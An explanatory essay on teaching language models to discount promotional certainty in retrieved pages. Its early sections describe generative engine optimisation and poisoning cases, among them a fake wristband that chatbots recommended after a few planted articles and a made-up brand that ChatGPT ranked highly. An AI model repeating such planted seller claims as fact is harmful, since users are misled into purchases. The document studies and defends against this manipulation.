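# Training language models to discount promotional certainty in retrieved sources

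## How marketing pages reach a model and what they claim

A language model's training ends on some date, so many products built on these models, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, search the web before they answer. A good share of the results comes from sellers, who confidently state that their product works or that their market will triple. People who visit such a page see the logo, prices and order button and discount the claims accordingly, but people who read the same claims in an AI answer may see none of these signs.

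Promotional certainty is confidence in a text that comes from its author's wish to sell or persuade rather than from the evidence. Discounting it means giving each claim the weight its evidence deserves and wording the answer to match, without discarding the page.

Developers have two main ways to teach a model to discount promotional certainty. In fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples until its output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Either way, part of the aim is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often its statements are correct. For example, when a calibrated model gives claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them are.

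### From the question to the answer

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether a home battery is worth the money. Many products answer such questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the model's input next to the question. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical sequence. One model breaks the question into simpler search queries, such as "home battery savings" and "home battery payback time". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query. A second model summarizes those pages, and a third writes the answer from the summaries, with citations attached to its sentences. Some designs skip the summaries and put whole pages into the input.

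The assistant also has to start a search, and often it does not. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no web search. The chance that a page is cited is therefore the chance of a search, multiplied by the chance that the search finds the page, multiplied by the chance that the model cites the page once it has it. If the assistant searches half the time, finds the battery maker's page in one search out of ten, and cites the page four out of every ten times it finds it, the page is cited in 2% of answers.

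Sellers can write or arrange their web pages so that search engines rank them higher, which is called search engine optimisation (SEO). A newer practice, generative engine optimisation (GEO), means writing pages so that AI systems cite them or repeat what they say. Sellers can also publish reviews, "top ten" articles and forum posts under other names, and these enter the model's input as separate documents.

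A search agent is a model that decides what to search for, which pages to read and when to answer. It repeats this loop many times, which gives it more chances to check a claim but also to pick up a bad page.

### Two faults on one page

Suppose the marketing staff at the battery maker, an invented company, write on its page that the product "cuts bills by 40%" and that the home-battery market "will reach $90 billion by 2030". A careless assistant tells the homeowner that home batteries cut bills by 40% and that the market will reach $90 billion by 2030, with a link to the page after each statement. The citations are accurate in the narrow sense that both statements are on the page.

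The 40% is an untested claim about the present. Somebody could test it by comparing the bills of households with and without the battery over a year, but the page offers no such comparison. It also omits which bill fell by 40%, under which tariff, and whether the house had solar panels. The figure may be true of one sunny house with cheap electricity at night. Until someone independent measures it, the homeowner has only the word of the maker, an interested source that gains if the reader believes the claim.

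The $90 billion figure is a projection, so no measurement can settle it before 2030. It rests on assumptions about prices, subsidies and demand, but the words "will reach" present it as certain. The maker's motives have limited bearing on this uncertainty, because a forecast from a university with nothing to sell would also depend on assumptions.

The remedies differ as well. For the 40%, the assistant should look for an independent test and, if it finds none, attribute the figure to the maker. For the $90 billion, a search for confirmation does little good, since the other pages it finds may simply repeat the same forecast. The answer should name the forecaster and the date and call the number a forecast. (It could also leave the number out, as the size of the market has little to do with whether this homeowner should buy a battery.)

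Forecasts for the GEO industry show how little such numbers can mean. The Chinese firm iiMedia Research expects the global industry to reach $266.3 billion by 2030 (cited in Lv, *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*). Another firm, Global Info Research, expects $7.3 billion by 2031 (cited in Caixin Global, 2026). The larger forecast is about 36 times the smaller. Disagreement about future growth cannot explain the gap, because iiMedia's figure for 2025 was already $11.3 billion, more than Global Info Research expects for 2031. The two firms are presumably counting different things. A GEO agency could present either forecast as certain, and a reader who saw only that agency's page would not learn that the other existed.

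### Sellers' pages in real answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a research tool in which a lead agent sends out several subagents to search in parallel. According to its engineers' June 2025 account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, human testers noticed that early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. (Content farms publish articles in bulk to catch search traffic.) The engineers then added rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

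This engineering anecdote is informative, though it is not a measurement. The content farms were presumably trying to rank in ordinary search results, and the agents picked up the bias along with the results, without anyone having to target them. The design adds another risk because each subagent condenses what it finds for the lead agent, which may then receive "home batteries cut bills by 40%" with no indication that the claim came from a shop.

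By March 2026 sellers were targeting the models directly. On March 15 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme, the 315 Gala, to the generative engine optimization (GEO) trade. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project (2026), the insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform, to produce specifications, reviews by fictional customers and praise from non-existent experts within hours. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the wristband, and three days later several platforms were. Caixin Global puts the number of fake articles at a little over ten. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that two chatbots, which the broadcaster did not name, ranked the wristband among their top choices when asked about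 smart health bracelets in general.

The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that one chatbot described the wristband as having "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors". The model repeated these claims even though it had enough general knowledge, without knowing the wristband market, to recognise them as implausible. Our battery maker's 40% is at least plausible, so it would be much harder to catch. A day after the programme, some users were still getting the recommendation, though most chatbots later stated that the product was not real.

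The broadcaster staged only one demonstration, which shows that the trick can work but not how often. Firms in the trade make larger claims. CGTN (2026) reports that one provider promised a place in the top three on virtually any AI platform and claimed more than 200 clients in a year, and that some providers also offered to plant false information about a client's rivals. Another provider, in Lv's report, quoted 3,600 yuan (about $522) per quarter for a single keyword, with results within seven working days. These providers are describing their own services, so their claims deserve the same skepticism as the battery maker's.

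*How easy is it to game AI search results?*, an October 2026 episode from Marketplace, mentions a deodorant brand that a researcher made up and that ChatGPT ranked ahead of real ones. According to *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, the researcher, Burke, paid $11.25 for a web address, built a three-page site in about an hour and published one launch post on the newsletter platform Substack. Burke used no fake reviews or paid coverage, so a seller's own page can be enough to get a product ranked highly.

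Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the tools mostly did not pick up the researchers' other topics. One likely reason for the difference is competition from other pages. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in The Star, considers niche topics the easiest to manipulate because the AI has few other sources to use. An invented concept has no competing pages, and Burke had built the deodorant site around narrow search terms such as "colloidal oatmeal". Researchers have also built controlled versions of such tests, including the FORGE benchmark.

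Search companies and regulators have started to respond. Google counts attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. PPC Land (2026) dates this clarification to May 15, 2026 and describes it as existing rules applied to a new surface. China's internet regulator has opened a four-month campaign that covers AI data poisoning, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). This kind of enforcement suits fake brands and mass posting. It does much less about a real company that publishes an optimistic number for an existing battery on its own website, so the model has to discount that number itself.

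### Which wording wins a place in the answer

The first large experiment on GEO suggests that models mostly do not defer to a confident tone, or at least that GPT-3.5, now long out of date, did not. Aggarwal and colleagues took 10,000 queries, attached the top five Google results to each, and tested on a held-out part of the set, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers. For each query, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer then drew on that page.

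Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, multiplies the number of words in each sentence that cites the page by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences in the answer. A sentence at the end counts for a little over a third of what it would at the top. They also had a language model judge how prominent and influential each page was. They scaled both scores so that the five pages share 100 points.

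| Change to the page | Position-adjusted word count | Model-judged impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| More keywords | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Added source citations | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Quotations raised the word-count score by about 41%, and statistics raised it by about 31%. Aggarwal and colleagues reported "no significant improvement" from a more persuasive and authoritative tone, although both scores rose somewhat and the tone helped more on debate-style and historical questions. Martinez reviewed the later literature and rates the support for authoritative tone as "weak and unstable".

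That is mildly good news, but the homeowner needs to know more than the experiment measured. It measured how much of the answer came from a page, not whether the model repeated the page's claims as fact or hedged them. Even if the word "will" gains a page no extra space in the answer, the model can still copy the word.

The changes that did work are more worrying because, as Martinez notes, the rewriting model was not strongly constrained to add only true statistics. In one example, on whether robots should replace human workers, it inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. "Cuts bills by 40%" is the same kind of short, numerical claim that is easy to copy.

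The study does not show that a page can gain 40% more visibility in ChatGPT, though people in the GEO trade often quote it as proof. All five pages were already in the model's input, so the experiment did not test whether a rewrite helps a page get there. Fixed recipes have also generalized poorly. In C-SEO Bench, a later test that Martinez describes, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area showed a significant gain.

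*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-made recipes with learned ones. For each of thousands of queries, the AutoGEO system takes the two pages that differ most in how much the answer used them and has a language model explain why the answer used one more than the other. It then condenses the explanations into a list of rules, which a strong model can follow to rewrite any page. The researchers also trained a small, inexpensive model to do this rewriting, first by fine-tuning it on the strong model's rewrites and then with reinforcement learning.

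The gains averaged 35.99% but varied widely. On research-style questions, a rewritten page's share of the answer rose from about 20 points to 44 with a Gemini model, and from 20 to 31 with a Claude model. On shopping questions, the share with the Claude model rose only from 20.7 to 23.5. All the answering models were small and are now old. When Wu and colleagues re-ran the authoritative-tone rewrite on shopping questions with Gemini, it added only about a point and a half. AutoGEO also started with five pages already in the input, and rewriting may make a page less likely to get that far. Martinez cites SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the search stage, where rewriting only the body text made pages harder to find and cut final citations by about 6%. The losses could be larger under AutoGEO.

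AutoGEO's rules make marketing harder to recognize by its style. On the research questions, it produced much the same advice for all three model families: cite credible sources, give specific evidence, put the conclusion first, and keep a neutral tone free of promotional or biased language. A battery maker following this advice would delete "revolutionary" but keep the 40% figure. The small model's training rewarded visibility, following the rules and faithfulness to the original page, but a faithful rewrite can still repeat a central number that nobody has tested.

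## How far an interested source's confidence should move a reader

If a battery maker follows AutoGEO's advice, the homeowner's assistant reads a calm, well-cited page claiming that the battery "cuts bills by 40%". The page contains no hype to discount, so the assistant has to estimate how likely the maker was to print that claim if it were false. Probability theory can then be used to calculate how much the assistant's belief should change, and researchers can compare a model's trust in a seller with that amount.

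### The update in odds form

Let T be the claim that the battery would cut this home's bills by about 40%, and let S be the event that a source states it. P(T | S) means the probability of T given S. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

P(not T | S) = P(S | not T) × P(not T) / P(S)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(S), which is hard to estimate, and leaves

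P(T | S) / P(not T | S) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | not T)]

The posterior odds (the odds after reading) equal the prior odds (the odds before reading) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the homeowner starts with a probability of 0.30 that the saving is real, which is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The maker would print the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability to about 0.32. An independent tester would report the saving with probability 0.80 if it were real and 0.10 if it were not. That likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the same starting odds to 3.4 and the probability to about 0.77.

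These inputs are invented, but they illustrate what gives a source weight. Although the tester is less likely than the maker to report a real saving, it is persuasive because it is unlikely to report a saving that does not exist.

Confident wording has its own likelihood ratio. If the maker's copywriters choose "cuts" over "may cut" 99% of the time whatever the evidence, the verb's ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from it. But if a tester writes "cuts" after a year of measurements and "may cut" after a month, the reader can infer from the verb how much evidence the tester has.

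A ratio near 1 leaves belief roughly where it was. A homeowner with good reasons to start at 0.70 would end at about 0.72 after reading the maker's page. Disbelieving the claim because a seller made it would make sense only if the homeowner thought makers printed it less often when it was true. A page without the claim, however, should lower belief from 0.30 to about 0.13, because with the same inputs a maker omits the claim with probability 0.05 if the saving is real and 0.15 if it is not.

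Readers can multiply the ratios of several sources only if each source checked for itself. Copied claims need different arithmetic.

### Deriving the numbers from the seller's motive

The 0.85 is the unreliable input. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) derives such probabilities from what the speaker wants. It builds on the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose these words over others. The framework usually assumes a helpful speaker, but the paper's model allows the speaker to be anything from selfless to selfish.

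They start with what the speaker is trying to achieve, which they call the joint reward:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here a is an action the listener might take, such as buying the battery. R_L(a) is the action's value to the listener, and R_S(a) is its value to the speaker. The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about their own gain.

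The speaker then chooses words by imagining a trusting listener who takes them at face value:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp{ β_S × Σ_a R_joint(a) × π_L(a | u) }

P_S is the probability that the speaker makes the statement u. π_L(a | u) is the probability that the trusting listener takes action a after hearing u, and Σ_a sums over all available actions. β_S sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding statement; at 0 the choice is random. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to make the probabilities of all possible statements add up to 1.

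Finally, a vigilant listener reasons backwards from the words to the truth:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

P_L(R_L | u) is the listener's belief about their own gain from the action after hearing u. P(R_S), P(R_L) and P(λ) are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's gain, the listener's own gain and the speaker's benevolence. The sum runs over every combination of speaker's gain and benevolence that the listener considers possible. This is Bayes' rule again, with likelihoods from a model of the speaker.

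In an example with invented numbers, buying is worth +1 to the homeowner if the battery works as claimed and −1 if it does not, and +1 to the maker either way. Not buying is worth 0 to both. The maker can praise the battery or warn against it, and a trusting reader buys with probability 0.9 after praise and 0.1 after a warning. For a maker with λ = 0.25, the joint reward of a sale is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 if the battery works as claimed and −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 if it does not. With β_S = 5, the formula gives a 0.98 probability of praise for a good battery and 0.88 for a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is almost the same as before.

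| Benevolence λ | Chance of praise, good battery | Chance of praise, bad battery | Belief after praise, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The size of the maker's gain matters too. With λ still at 0.25, praise from a maker who earns nothing from the sale would raise belief to 0.54, and praise from one who earns twice as much as before would hardly move it from 0.30. The profit already accounts for the praise, so the reader has less reason to think that a good battery prompted it. Psychologists call this "explaining away."

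Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They asked 77 American adults to rate a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered the ratings, but by less when participants thought the person cared about them. Ratings fell below the neutral point when the recommendation came from a stranger, so some participants apparently suspected that the card was bad.

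A longer paper on the model, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, reports a test with 626 people that added house purchases and medical prescriptions. The average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher (1 is a perfect match) in all three settings. A crude rule that subtracts the incentive from the speaker's benevolence predicted the judgments about as well, which makes the model's result less impressive.

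The crude rule failed in another experiment, with 555 people, in which the speaker and listener gained together. In the credit-card case, the two split the bonus. Larger incentives now raised trust, as the rational model predicted, while the crude rule's predictions for the credit card correlated with people's answers at −0.59. Similarly, a home-battery installer might take a share of the measured savings instead of a fee. That stake would be a reason to trust the installer, and a language model that had learned to discount every source with a financial interest would wrongly discount this one.

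The model can serve as a standard because it follows from Bayes' rule. Its agreement with human judgment doesn't justify using it that way, since people could be wrong in the same way. Its results are only as good as the guesses about λ and the payoffs.

Readers can sometimes improve those guesses from the text itself. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who infers both the truth and the speaker's bias from the same words. In the weak evidence effect, a weak argument for a conclusion can lower belief in it, because a motivated speaker would have used a better one if it existed. A maker whose best support for the 40% is a letter from one happy customer probably has no year-long trial to show. The paper also models speakers who expect this scrutiny and want to appear unbiased. A marketing team is doing roughly this when it deletes "revolutionary" from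 the page.

### Doubts about motive and doubts about competence

So far the speaker has known the truth but been tempted to shade it. A source can also be honest and wrong. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, in *Epistemic trust*, treat an informant's knowledge and intent as separate things for a learner to infer. Doubt about a source's knowledge affects the odds differently from doubt about its intent.

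A neighbour who owns the battery has nothing to sell but reads electricity bills carelessly, and reports a large saving with probability 0.60 if it is real and 0.45 if it is not. The neighbour's praise moves the homeowner from 0.30 to 0.36, and a complaint moves the homeowner down to 0.24. The maker's praise moved the homeowner only to 0.32, but the absence of any savings claim on the maker's page moved the homeowner down to 0.13. The neighbour's good and bad reports both carry a little weight because careless people err in both directions, whereas sellers err in their own favour. A seller's praise is therefore almost no evidence of a saving, but the lack of a claim can be strong evidence against one.

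Asking twenty neighbours would average out much of their carelessness, but the maker's brochure, newsletter and app description share a bias that reading all three would not remove, because the same people wrote them with the same aim.

The maker may also be the most competent source available, since its engineers have presumably tested the battery more than anyone else. An assistant that merges doubts about motive and competence into a single trust score loses this distinction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the rational model as a benchmark for language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* and note that a complete standard would have to combine motive with competence. Nobody has yet settled how to do that for sales pages, so for now the rational model covers only motive.

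### When an interested source is still informative

Economists have studied the same question from the seller's side, asking what a seller can still convey to suspicious readers. The answer depends mostly on whether anyone can check the statement and how much the seller stands to lose if it is false.

Cheap talk is the name for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender and a receiver whose interests only partly agree. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible truths into blocks and reveals only which block the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in the proof; the theorem stands.)

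Suppose the true saving is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 50%. The homeowner wants an accurate estimate, and the maker wants the homeowner's estimate to be 5 points too high. The maker cannot credibly communicate an exact figure, because the homeowner would expect 5 points of padding, the maker would pad further to compensate, and so on. The maker can still credibly say whether the saving is "low" (below 15%) or "high" (above 15%). The homeowner then assumes the midpoint of the range, which is 7.5% for "low" and 32.5% for "high". A maker whose battery saves exactly 15% would like the homeowner to believe 20%, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Makers whose batteries save less than 15% prefer "low", and those whose batteries save more prefer "high". In this setting, the homeowner should take a claim of "40%" to mean only "high".

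Sobel and Crawford also showed that, under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. If the maker in the example wanted the estimate to be at least 12.5 points too high, even a choice between "low" and "high" would not be credible, and the page would be uninformative. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, but only "babbling", or uninformative messages, remains when they are directly opposed. A maker who wants the sale whatever the battery saves never has a reason to choose "low", so unverifiable praise from that maker is also babbling.

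Most sellers face fines, refunds or lost reputation for a false statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers expect this and adjust for it. Honesty then hurts the sender, because when a maker truthfully writes 25%, readers assume the real figure is lower. As the penalty shrinks, statements move further from the truth and more senders crowd together at the highest claims, where readers cannot tell them apart.

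Kartik's result implies that readers should often shrink an exaggerated number rather than discard it, and that the most extreme claims are the hardest to learn from. The odds calculation illustrates the value of enforcement. If the threat of a fine cut the maker's chance of printing the 40% figure when it was false from 0.85 to 0.40, the same claim would raise the homeowner's belief from 0.30 to about 0.50.

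Sellers can also show evidence that buyers can check. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of such verifiable disclosure, in which sellers may hide facts but cannot falsify them. Suppose three makers have official test results showing that their batteries return 95%, 90% and 85% of the energy stored in them. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 90%, so the best maker publishes its result. Buyers then assume 87.5% for the other two, so the 90% maker publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the last maker's figure is 85%. Economists call this process "unravelling", and in theory it reveals all the results without relying on the sellers' honesty.

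It works only if buyers know that the results exist and notice when they are missing. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed good news and held back bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the gaps unless they got repeated feedback. An assistant that summarizes a page can make the same mistake, since a summary covers what is on the page. The summary will not mention that the maker's comparison of household bills is missing unless the assistant looks for one.

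True statements can also mislead. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They built simulated listeners that consider what else a speaker could have said. These listeners recovered the truth more accurately than credulous ones, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade. They also learned more slowly, so an assistant that reads only a few pages may not get the full benefit.

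Rival sellers can supply some of what an interested source leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among parties with verifiable information does not generally protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker. It helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Ten battery makers all want the homeowner to believe that batteries save money, but a company that sells only solar panels, or a utility that would lose revenue, has a reason to publish the disappointing trial.

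Admissions against interest are the easiest case. Suppose the maker's page states that the battery saves little on a flat electricity tariff. A maker might print that with probability 0.20 if it were true and perhaps 0.01 if it were false, a ratio of 20. A homeowner who gave the statement a probability of 0.30 should now raise it to about 0.90. The added trust applies only to the admission. A seller can admit a small flaw to look candid about everything else, and the admission does not verify the 40%.

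### The extra discount for forecasts

One of Milgrom's examples is a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The buyer can check the purchase price on the chart today, but the fuel costs depend on prices over the next fifteen or twenty years, which even an honest salesman does not know.

A forecast therefore needs a correction for slant and another for error. Suppose past growth suggests that the home-battery market will be worth $50 billion in 2030, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of $20 billion, and the maker's page says $90 billion. The reader expects sellers to pick forecasts about $15 billion too high, and knows that even neutral forecasts of this kind miss by about $30 billion. If the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

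estimate = base + w × (forecast − slant − base), where w = 20² / (20² + 30²) ≈ 0.31

The estimate is 50 + 0.31 × 25, or about $58 billion, with a standard deviation of about $17 billion. If a disinterested university had published the same $90 billion forecast, the slant would be zero and the estimate would be about $62 billion. With these invented inputs, most of the discount comes from forecasting error.

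The size of the corrections should depend on how accurate commercial forecasts have been. Some of the best records come from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), listed shells that raise money and then merge with a private firm to take it public. American law protected forecasts in these mergers more than in ordinary share offerings, so the firms published many, and researchers could later check them against actual revenue. The incentives resemble the battery maker's. According to *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021), which covers 142 such deals, sponsors want shareholders to approve the merger and the private firms want a higher price. Over 90% of the firms gave at least one forecast.

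*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that SPAC firms met 35% of the revenue projections that had come due. A forecaster who aimed for the middle of the likely range would meet about half. The SPAC firms projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while firms that had recently gone public in the ordinary way grew by 41% and a matched sample of listed companies by 36%. Over four years, annual growth of 116% multiplies revenue by about 22, and annual growth of 41% by about 4.

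Accuracy fell quickly as firms forecast further ahead. The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* shows that firms met or beat 42% of 102 forecasts for one year ahead, but only 21% of 39 forecasts for two years ahead. The long forecasts had mostly served to support the merger. Blankespoor and colleagues report that only 38% of firms issued any guidance in the year after the merger, and that it looked ahead about seven months on average.

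These were young companies forecasting their own sales, so an assistant should not apply the 21% directly to a forecast for a whole market. The direction of the error and its growth in longer-range forecasts probably carry over better than the exact rates.

Forecasts of whole markets are harder to score. Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, predicted that a quarter of all people would be in the metaverse for an hour or more each day by 2026. The prediction has no probability or range, and the result would depend heavily on which online activities count as the metaverse. IPVM's *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* quotes an insider who says that people writing cheap reports take a larger firm's figure for one year, assume a convenient growth rate and extend the series. This is one person's account of the low end of the market research trade, so it cannot show how common the practice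 is, but it does explain how a forecast can have a precise figure and almost no evidence.

Commercial forecasts can also be too low. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews forecasts made around the start of the AI boom and finds many of them too cautious. A 2022 forecast had the semiconductor market reaching $1 trillion in 2030, but Bajarin puts that milestone in 2026. Bajarin's firm sells market analysis, and the piece covers an industry that boomed, so it is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Still, a model that had learned to halve every market forecast would have done badly here. A model should correct for error by widening the range and moving the estimate towards what similar cases suggest, even when that means raising the estimate.

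### What sellers know best

One objection is that sellers are often the best source. The company that makes a battery knows its price, dimensions and warranty best, and an assistant that distrusted the company's page might answer from an out-of-date review instead.

The likelihood ratio accounts for this if the assistant applies it to each claim rather than to the page as a whole. Suppose the maker's shop lists the battery at $8,000. The maker would show that figure with probability 0.98 if it were the price and perhaps 0.02 if it were not, because a customer would discover the error at the checkout. The ratio is 49, which should raise a homeowner's confidence from 30% to about 95%. The ratio for the 40% claim on the same page was 1.12. A simpler reason to trust the page on price and warranty terms is that the seller sets them, so publishing an offer comes close to making it true.

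Specifications fall in between. The maker's engineers measure the storage capacity, and a buyer with the right equipment could check it, so making up a figure is risky. But the maker chooses the test conditions. A capacity measured on a new battery at room temperature can be accurate and still mislead someone who plans to keep the battery in an unheated garage for ten years. The assistant can report the figure with some confidence if it also reports the conditions.

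The objection partly holds even for forecasts. Yao (2026), in *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, points out that a detailed plan gives skilled investors something to test. The carmaker Polestar, for example, gave target launch years for three future models in its 2021 SPAC deal. Two of the dates proved optimistic, but an investor could at least have questioned each one. Less experienced investors may take such plans too literally, and Yao notes that projections can "sound more certain than they really are".

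Yao then simulated the effect of American rules from 2024 that raised the legal risk of publishing such projections. In the simulation, the rules spared less sophisticated investors about $5.75 billion in losses but lowered the value of late-stage private firms by about $9.80 billion, mainly by making it harder for them to raise money. Those costs come from a simulated financing market, so they do not apply to an assistant that discounts a forecast in its answer. But the assistant can use Yao's preferred remedy, which is to keep the projections and state the key assumptions and downside cases more clearly. For the battery maker's $90 billion, the assistant would add what the forecast assumes about subsidies and prices, if the page gives that information.

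## Telling projections and promotional wording from reported facts

An assistant that weighs each claim separately has to work out what kind of claim each one is. On the battery maker's page, a test result, a savings figure and a market forecast can follow one another in the same confident tone. The assistant can label the sentences itself or leave the job to a classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories. The labels should describe the sentence and not the site, so that a forecast counts as a forecast in a shop and in a university report alike. (Ratings of whole sources are a separate tool.)

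### Five questions about each sentence

Suppose the maker's page contains this paragraph:

> Our revolutionary battery cuts household bills by 40%. In our laboratory, it returned 90% of the energy stored in it. The home-battery market will reach $90 billion by 2030. There has never been a better time to switch.

For each sentence, the assistant needs to determine who asserts it, whether it reports a measurement or a prediction, whether anyone could check it, what evidence the page gives, and whether an earlier version contained a hedge (a word or phrase that signals doubt). For example, the maker's engineers might have originally written "up to 40% in homes with solar panels", and a research firm might have written that the market "could reach $90 billion if subsidies continue".

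| Claim | Who asserts it | Measured or predicted | Checkable | Evidence on the page | Lost hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts bills by 40% | The maker | Unclear | Yes, with a trial | None | "Up to", "with solar panels" |
| Returned 90% of stored energy | The maker's laboratory | Measured | Yes, by repeating the test | A test, without its conditions | None known |
| Market will reach $90 billion | The maker, repeating a research firm | Predicted | Not before 2030 | None | "Could", "if subsidies continue" |
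| Never a better time to switch | The maker | Neither | No | None | None |

Some of these answers are not on the page. The present-tense "cuts" would look the same whether the 40% came from real bills or a spreadsheet projection. The page also doesn't name the research firm behind the forecast, so the forecast appears to be the maker's own. A reader would have to find the engineers' report and the original forecast to see that the hedges had been dropped.

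The last sentence in the paragraph is what American advertising law calls puffery, which is boasting so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. Courts generally do not treat puffery as a false claim. "Cuts bills by 40%" is different, because a year of bills could prove it wrong. An assistant can apply the same test by asking what observation would show that a statement is false. If none would, the statement gives the homeowner no information and the assistant can omit it. The legal rule depends on buyers recognising a sales pitch. That assumption fails when an assistant tells the homeowner "now is an excellent time to switch", because the boast no longer seems to come from a seller.

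### Promotional adjectives

Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. The word "revolutionary" falls under research on hype. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) defines hype as overblown or subjective wording that researchers use to make their own work look better. The study looked at applications that had won grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Grant applicants are also promoting something, but to expert readers.

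The researchers chose 11 adjectives that express novelty, such as "first", "novel" and "revolutionary", and sampled 50 sentences for each. Three annotators then used written rules to decide which uses were hype. The adjective had to express a positive judgment, which excluded "first" in "first step". Extreme words such as "groundbreaking" counted almost automatically. Other adjectives counted if deleting them left the meaning intact, as in "we developed innovative technologies", but not if the sentence gave a reason for them, as in "innovative because no previous research" had tried something. Adjectives also counted if they came with an intensifier ("truly novel") or a second promotional adjective ("innovative and creative"). In doubtful cases, the annotators judged the tone of the whole sentence.

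Even with these rules, the annotators disagreed on 119 of the 550 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 between pairs of annotators. After discussion it rose to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the team discarded 13 sentences they could not settle. Agreement with a new annotator working from the rules alone would probably be closer to the earlier figures.

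The team trained several models on 80% of the remaining 537 sentences and tested them on the rest. They also tested two general language models, which they only prompted, and a person who had not seen the rules.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, better of two prompts | 65.7% |
| Always answering "hype" | 73.1% |
| Best traditional classifier | 79.6% |
| Person without the rules | 82.4% |
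| GPT-4o-mini, best of three prompts | 83.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 86.1% |

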